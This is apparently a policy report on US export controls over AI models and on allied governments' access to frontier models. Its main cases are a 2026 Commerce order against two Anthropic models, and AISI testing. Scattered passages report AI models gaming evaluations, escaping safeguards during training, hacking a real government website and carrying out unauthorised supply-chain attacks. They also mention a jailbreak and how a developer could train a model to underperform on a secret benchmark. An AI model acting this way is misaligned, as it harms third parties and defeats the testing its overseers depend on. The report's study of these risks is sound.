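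One company suggested that Canada join the new framework, and another proposed a general licence for sending unclassified items on to NATO and Five Eyes countries in support of AUKUS. The State Department refused both. Congress had authorised the exemption only for Australia and Britain, and Canada has an older ITAR exemption with different terms. New Zealand has neither exemption, so Five Eyes members are not treated equally even for unclassified military software.

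### A sonar-recognition model

Suppose an American contractor has trained a model on recordings from the US Navy to tell classes of submarine apart by sound, and wants to send the weights to a sonar company in Dorset.

The model was built to work with naval sonar, so ITAR almost certainly applies. The contractor must have registered with the State Department, and the Dorset company must be an authorised user. The contractor then checks the model against the excluded list. Naval sonar generally belongs in the Munitions List's military electronics category. Parts of that category are excluded, some only when the material is classified. If the model is excluded, the contractor needs a licence and can expect the application to be handled quickly.

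If it does not, the contractor needs no licence. But if the weights are classified because the recordings were, the contractor still needs the US Navy, or whichever authority controls the recordings, to approve the model's release to Britain. The exemption removes only the licensing step, which is probably not the slowest step for a classified model.

### A general model adapted with military data

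Suppose the Pentagon pays a contractor to adapt a commercial language model for military use. The export rules that apply depend on the training data. A model trained on supply schedules might remain under the EAR, and the National Law Review suggests that some predictive maintenance tools also fall there. If the training data included repair manuals for a fighter's radar, the adapted weights might count as ITAR technical data, because a user could learn from the model how to repair a controlled weapon. Training on targeting rules would make ITAR even more likely to apply.

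The contractor might keep the military training in a separate module, leaving the commercial model as it was. It could then argue that only the module was under ITAR and send it to an authorised British user who already had the commercial model. The State Department might not accept this, particularly if the contractor had designed the two parts to work only together. A jurisdiction ruling would settle the question, but the contractor might need a new one after each substantial round of training.

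Even if the exemption allowed the transfer under export law, the commercial model's software licence would still apply, so the British user might also need an agreement with the original developer.

### An unmodified commercial frontier model

A general commercial model not adapted for a weapon is unlikely to be on the Munitions List. If it is not, ITAR does not control it, and its developer does not need the exemption in section 126.7. The model instead falls under the EAR, and the Biden-era rule that would have put certain weights on the Commerce Department's list is gone. A developer can normally sell access to British customers without using AUKUS.

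The 2024 EAR change offers little protection if Washington decides to intervene. It removed specific licence requirements but did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing new ones. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic applied to all foreign nationals, including the British and Australian citizens who were supposed to benefit from easier trade.

If the United States lawfully classified a frontier model, Britain and Australia might briefly benefit. The Munitions List has a category for classified items not listed elsewhere on it. A classified model could therefore move from the EAR to ITAR, and the AUKUS exemption might apply to it for the first time, though officials would still have to approve its release.

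The State Department could prevent that by adding such models to the excluded list. It treats these rules as a foreign affairs matter, exempt from the usual public comment and waiting periods, so the change could take effect as soon as it published a notice.

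## Export orders that bar foreign nationals from a model

The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allies with which the United States shares nuclear and intelligence secrets. Officials combined the deemed export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, with the power to require one company, by private letter, to get a licence.

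### Deemed exports

The EAR, the Commerce Department's export rules, treat a deemed export as going to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so an American laboratory can treat a British engineer with a green card like an American. Sharing controlled technology with a British engineer on a temporary visa, however, counts as exporting it to Britain.

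The deemed export rule usually does little harm to citizens of allied countries. If an American company may send a technology to Britain without a licence, it may also show it to a British citizen in the United States without one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. But if Commerce requires a licence for every country, the company needs one to show the technology to a British citizen, just as it would for a Russian.

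### "Is informed" letters

Commerce normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment, and does not bind the company's competitors.

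BIS has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that they do not have to approve these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

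### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Officials then learned, reportedly from Amazon, that someone had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

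Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS replaced or withdrew it, and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

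The letter made no exception for nationals of Five Eyes or AUKUS countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented and says it covered every foreign person, regardless of country or end use. The AUKUS exemption did not apply because it covers military items. A Canadian at Anthropic in San Francisco who had helped build Fable 5 would have needed a licence to keep using it.

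Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about those services. The regulation much less obviously justifies barring civilian users in allied countries, such as a hospital in Leeds, from using Fable 5.

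Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about these points on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had that military intelligence services would use the models.

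### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the administration's decision. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon usable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon.

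Officials were also concerned that some of the Anthropic partners that already had Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If that is right, it helps explain why nobody exempted allies as a group, since a company in an allied country can also give an adversary access to the model.

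*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the best general argument for acting quickly. A government cannot take back a capability that has spread, so if it waits for proof that a model adds something new, it may act too late. Hoefer contrasts this argument with the view that controls make sense only when a model lets an adversary do more than it already could.

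Anthropic relied on the second view. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen the technique find were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar ones. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company said it supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and set out in statute.

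If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order denied adversaries very little, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. *The Anthropic episode*, by the French legal scholar Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading for this reason. But this argument concerns only what one jailbreak of Fable 5 had exposed. Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards from the start, and Anthropic had itself restricted it because of its capabilities.

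### Why Americans lost access too

The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell who was American. A customer's email address and payment card do not establish citizenship, and many requests reach Anthropic through other companies' software. If an American bank built Fable 5 into a programming tool that its staff used in Ohio and Toronto, Anthropic might see only the bank's account. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check the nationality of each person whose work passed through the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for these indirect connections.

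Christakis also offers a legal explanation for why the order applied only to foreigners. Export law gives the government no obvious power over what an American does at home with an American model, and he finds no other statute that would have let it withdraw a model from everyone at short notice. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the models for all users. He concludes that they probably wanted a general shutdown and restricted foreigners because export law was the only legal tool they could use immediately. He still thinks nationality is a poor test of danger, since the order covered a British or French engineer defending a power grid but not an American criminal.

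During the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that the company wanted to be able to comply with the order. If Anthropic can identify which users are foreign, another such order might shut out only them. Allies would then be worse off than they were in June, because American customers would have less reason to complain.

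### The approved list and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

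Access under this arrangement depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A British engineer could use Mythos 5 again at an approved American company, but not at a water company in Yorkshire. The arrangement resembles the AUKUS list of authorised users, except that foreign companies had no published way to apply. Once officials were satisfied with the safeguards on Mythos 5, they restored it to American institutions and left allied governments waiting, which is evidence against reading the episode as a shutdown that just happened to use export law.

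Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic had added further safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The withdrawal did not resolve questions about Commerce's legal power, and the department could send another letter.

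### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's first letter treated the use of Fable 5 by someone in Toronto as an export, although she only types a question and receives text. She never sees any source code or the model weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers.

The best argument against this comes from the government's own past positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The bill has not become law, but it would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

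Commerce has a stronger argument if it focuses on the model's answers instead of the model. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and Rozenshtein points out that some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. Anthropic may well have exported technology to Canada if the user in Toronto receives working code for breaking into a power station, but not if she receives help with a tax return. Banning both kinds of answer would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models without identifying any type of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build.

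Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving people access looks more like giving them the technology. Similarly, a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR's deemed export rule does not cover the finished program.

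On this evidence, Commerce had a weak claim to control ordinary use of the model and a fairly strong claim to control its weights, which clearly count as technology. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein notes that these included some of the people Anthropic might need to repair the fault.

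No court ruled on the question before the order ended. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. The American company, which has software developers in Canada, said it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

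### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had treated allies very differently. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced models to any country. According to JD Supra, these were models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. But the rule sorted countries into three tiers and made exceptions for places that did not raise security concerns. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were in the top tier.

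The rule also did not restrict ordinary use. A British company could have kept querying a model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed in the United States. Of the five things an ally might receive, the rule restricted only the most revealing, the weights, and it made them easier for close allies to obtain. The June order also covered everyday use and put Britain under the same licence requirement as China.

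Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told his officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule remained in the regulations, although Harvard Law Review dates its repeal to that announcement and Rozenshtein dates it to President Trump's return to office. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News.

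When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the government still had a published control on model weights that it had chosen not to enforce. That control would have been of little use to him, because Anthropic was selling access to Fable 5 and keeping the weights.

BIS issued a rule on 15 November 2026 that formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it takes effect only on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. The rule mainly concerns chips. Exporters will need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

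Two of its features bear on the June dispute. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, but it has now claimed authority over some of it without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. It has also added a power to send "is informed" letters about specified items. An allied government will therefore lose a published rule that named it as a favoured destination, and BIS will have another way to write to companies privately.

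### How allied governments and researchers responded

A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both models before release, and that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's early access had not kept the models available to anyone else in Britain. The British government and the European Union both lobbied for exemptions, and reports suggested that Washington would not grant Britain's request, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026).

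In early June, days before the order, the EU had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A European Commission spokesman said that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. French politicians from the far left to the far right said much the same in stronger language, and one member of parliament called the order a "kill switch". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that a minister from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to help design controls instead of having them imposed. President Trump said that the United States was far ahead and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially".

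More than 100 American and allied security researchers signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people defending computer networks, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Christakis had also criticised the order, but he disagreed with Europeans who said they were better off without the models. He argued that European banks and hospitals needed the models to find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

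Some British companies concluded that the country needs its own model. A group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to help design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, though RUSI questions whether such projects will bring real independence. GMF considers full sovereignty unachievable and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls. The working group could not stop Commerce from sending another letter, but it could give allied governments some warning and a place to ask for exemptions before their hospitals and power companies lost access.

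## Early access and shared test results for allied governments

An allied government can learn a lot about a frontier model without holding its weights. Britain does this through AISI, under voluntary agreements with American developers. But its access also depends on Washington. In September 2026, the White House asked for new models to be withheld from AISI.

### What AISI receives and gives back

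AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AISI had nonetheless tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard. In a later Hansard answer, the same minister declined to give a running commentary on which models AISI was testing, so outsiders usually find out when AISI or the developer publishes something.

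AISI lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. In April 2024 AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Later that year they both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 AISI and the American institute, now called CAISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But neither institute can promise the other access to a model that its developer wants to withhold.

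The developers get expert testing in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States.

### A test of OpenAI's models

For some tests, AISI receives models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot buy. It used such models in Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far, and published the results on 1 December 2026.

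Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The corporate, management and research systems are separate, and the protections include encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no password and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems.

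| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the network and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The newspaper says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in a single fast run, since the median was about three times as long.

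The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was there to notice the intruder, AISI had switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the company's outer ones. But AISI calls the results a floor, because a larger budget or human help might improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that NCSC thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

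An ally that received only the figures in the table would not know about the router. Testers given supervised use of the model can read through what it did and find out why it succeeded.

The NCSC published advice based on the test. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the newest models could perhaps already break into some British company networks without human help. He advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

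OpenAI said that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company released the model to the public, with safeguards, two weeks before AISI published its results. Early access therefore let British officials study the model before its launch, but they published their advice only afterwards.

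### Section 3 of the June executive order

The White House order of 2 June 2026 set up a much more secret American testing process. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold and become covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.

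CAISI, AISI's American partner, belongs to the Commerce Department. The order requires the agencies to consult Commerce when they design the process, but does not list the department among those who advise the NSA director on individual models. British officials who want to know about a particular decision might therefore do better to ask through GCHQ.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then work together to choose which partners get early access. The framework must protect the developer's confidentiality and intellectual property, and nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licensing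 system.

The order does not mention allies, but it does not define "trusted partners" either, so the phrase could include AISI. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which need not be American. However, the order's examples of organisations that need help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Even if AISI counts as a trusted partner, it would come after the US government, and American officials would have a say in whether it got access.

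Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, notes that the order leaves open what determines the threshold and how much of this will become public. Her colleague Theo Bearman adds that the benchmarking process appears to have no role for independent testers. Both comments appear in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. Bearman also says that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers allowed them, and he favours longer access. Longer American reviews would probably be better, but under a US-first rule they would also keep allies waiting longer.

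### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, AISI had not tested the model, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

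In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access and said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This account of the letter comes from Mint, which draws on Politico's report.

The evidence for the White House request is weaker. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and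 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

AISI had access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so if the policy covered every new frontier model, it had not previously denied AISI early access. American agencies may have finished with those models before AISI started, in which case the September request continued existing practice. Otherwise, it was a new restriction.

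On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A Reuters story in The Straits Times repeated the Telegraph's report and said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. OpenAI's later statement about GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that AISI's access resumed, but it does not show whether American agencies had the model first.

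Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. When the Telegraph story appeared, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks, and AISI had published no test of it by late October. Later that month the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI can use the money to hire more testers, but the funding does not require any developer to give them a model.

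### Statements and agreements among the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about AI on 22 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026). The warning came ten days after the export order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that the agencies told business and political leaders to act at once because frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. American intelligence agencies and AISI had already received early access to both models, so at least two of the five countries had direct evidence. A public warning passes on very little of that evidence, so a bank in Auckland learns that it should hurry but not what the models did or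 which of its defences would fail.

In August the five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney and made a broader commitment. Their communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), promises closer work with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models". It does not specify who should have access or how soon. Its reference to supporting "secure innovation" closely follows the June order's language on trusted partners, so American officials could read the commitment as describing their own scheme, in which they help choose the partners. Britain published the text on 28 August, four days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only.

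Australia also has an agreement with Britain. *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes how Australia's new AI Safety Institute and Britain's AISI aim to share information on capabilities and risks, exchange good practice in testing, and do joint research. Unlike the 2024 agreement between AISI and its American counterpart, the overview does not mention access to models.

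AISI could therefore tell the Australians what it had learned from a model if the developer's confidentiality terms allowed it, but the Australians could not count on testing the model themselves. If the United States had classified the results, AISI would also need American consent to share them. Australia has good reason to want more than this. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

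### The arguments for and against American agencies going first

The argument for US-first review is that a model good at hacking will find flaws in almost any system its users target. American officials want to repair their own networks before more people learn what the model can do, and every additional tester adds a risk of leaks.

AISI has also had an accident, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or suppliers that other people rely on, and has since changed its security. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have been involved in security incidents during testing too, so the accident is a better argument for safer testing everywhere than for excluding Britain.

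A head start is most useful for systems that only Americans use, such as a Pentagon network with an unusual configuration, and much less useful for common software. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A hospital in Ohio and one in Leeds that use PHP need the same repair. PHP's maintainers cannot publish a repair for Americans alone, and once they publish it, attackers can study it to find the flaw. If American agencies kept such a flaw secret for 30 days while they protected government systems, most American hospitals would remain exposed along with the British ones.

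Delay also leaves allies less time to prepare. Haigh, citing AISI, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match frontier models after four to six months. If AISI could not test a model until a month after its release, Britain would lose between a sixth and a quarter of that time. Britain already faces AI-assisted attacks. One on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November left millions of benefit claimants unable to use many online services for days. There is no public evidence that earlier access to a particular model would have prevented it.

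AISI can report a fault in time for the developer to fix it before launch only if it gets the model before release. On 28 September, for instance, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A developer would want to know this before selling the model. American agencies might find such a fault themselves, but a benchmark of cyber capabilities mainly measures whether a model can carry out an attack, rather than whether it does so without being asked.

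The United States could achieve most of its aim without making AISI wait. AISI could test a model at the same time as American agencies, on machines that the developer runs, and agree to report any flaw in American government systems only to the US government until it was fixed. AISI's cyber tests use simulated networks, so it would rarely find such flaws. This arrangement would not satisfy officials who mainly worry about a leak from AISI itself, but they accept the same risk when they share submarine reactor designs.

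### Using a threshold that allies cannot see

The NSA has sensible reasons to keep its threshold secret. A developer that knew which tasks were in the benchmark could train a model to do badly at them and avoid the label. The tasks might also show hostile intelligence services which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous.

If the NSA told GCHQ only that a new model had passed the threshold, British officials could warn power companies to watch their networks more closely. But they could not tell the companies what to fix first, because they would not know whether the model was better at breaking into Windows networks or at finding flaws in industrial equipment.

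A score would help more, but only if the NSA also explained how it ran the test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of them as failures. AISI has found more generally that raising the computing limit changes how capable a model appears. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score can mislead too.

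The NSA could release the scores and methods to cleared British officials under an ordinary release marking. With the NSA's consent, NCSC could then write unclassified advice. The advice could be as good as what NCSC published after Zero Energy, but it might persuade fewer people. A company director deciding whether to pay for repairs within hours has more reason to agree after reading that a model took over a well-defended network for $168 than that the evidence is secret.

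American labels also would not help Britain judge models that the NSA had not assessed, or whose results it would not share. British officials will want to know when an open-weight Chinese model becomes as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. If AISI has tested both on the same network, it can find out without asking Washington. For this purpose, continued access to American models is more useful to Britain than a copy of the NSA's threshold. The NSA may have to revise that threshold often; De Zoete said AISI had expected its own test to last much longer.

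Allies without AISI's access are in a weaker position. In Sydney, the Five Eyes ministers discussed which characteristics of a model might require extra government scrutiny. This could lead to a threshold that all five countries can see, but so far the communiqué records only the discussion.

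## Google DeepMind and other developers working in allied countries

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models from outside the companies that make them, while Google DeepMind's researchers in London help build Gemini, one of the leading model families. An American secrecy order could therefore cut those researchers off from their own work. The US government can give orders to Google DeepMind's American parent company, but the researchers in London are subject to British law.

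### Who owns and runs Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its own laboratory in California. The British company still exists as DeepMind Technologies Limited. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its intermediate parent is Google LLC, and all of its £1.325 billion turnover came from research and development for other companies in the group. Other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, employ its staff. A customer who pays for research normally owns the results, so a method developed by the London team probably belongs to a company in California.

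Google does not announce where it trains Gemini or stores the weights. According to its accounts, the British company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. A large AI data centre can use several hundred times as much, so the big training runs must happen in data centres that other Google companies operate, most likely in the United States.

In August 2026 Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of its AI research and operations. He had moved to its headquarters in Mountain View, California, earlier that year, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, also moved there from Britain. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and long-time chief executive, became chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist and remains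 in London.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* that three DeepMind engineers saw this as a shift of power to California. Google denied it, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. But Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Google's chief executive, so if officials ordered Google to restrict a Gemini method, the person responsible for carrying out the order would be in the United States.

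### Its agreements with the two governments

Britain's technology department, DSIT, made a 36-month agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the laboratory's frontier models. The company named in the agreement is Google LLC, at its Californian address. The agreement is not legally binding, so if Washington told Google to withhold a model, Britain could not enforce the promise in court.

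A separate research agreement covers sharing data and ideas and publishing jointly. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial subjects: monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that Google DeepMind will also work with a new British biosecurity institute, for which the government has promised about $134 million.

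The American agreements involve more secrecy. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed in May 2026 to test Google DeepMind's models in classified environments before release. Testing a model on a classified computer does not make the model secret, although the results may be secret.

Google had signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon the month before. It lets the military use Gemini on secret networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but denies Google a veto over lawful operational decisions. The Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, though Breaking Defense (2026) noted that some were still finalising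 their contracts.

There is no public evidence that this deal classifies Gemini's weights or training recipe, or that London staff handle American secrets. People with security clearances in the United States can run a copy of Gemini on a military network without involving staff in London. But the more the Pentagon relies on Gemini, the more its officials will care that foreigners without clearances know how Google makes it.

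### Staff objections to military work

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work just before the company agreed to do it. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal and resigned in October.

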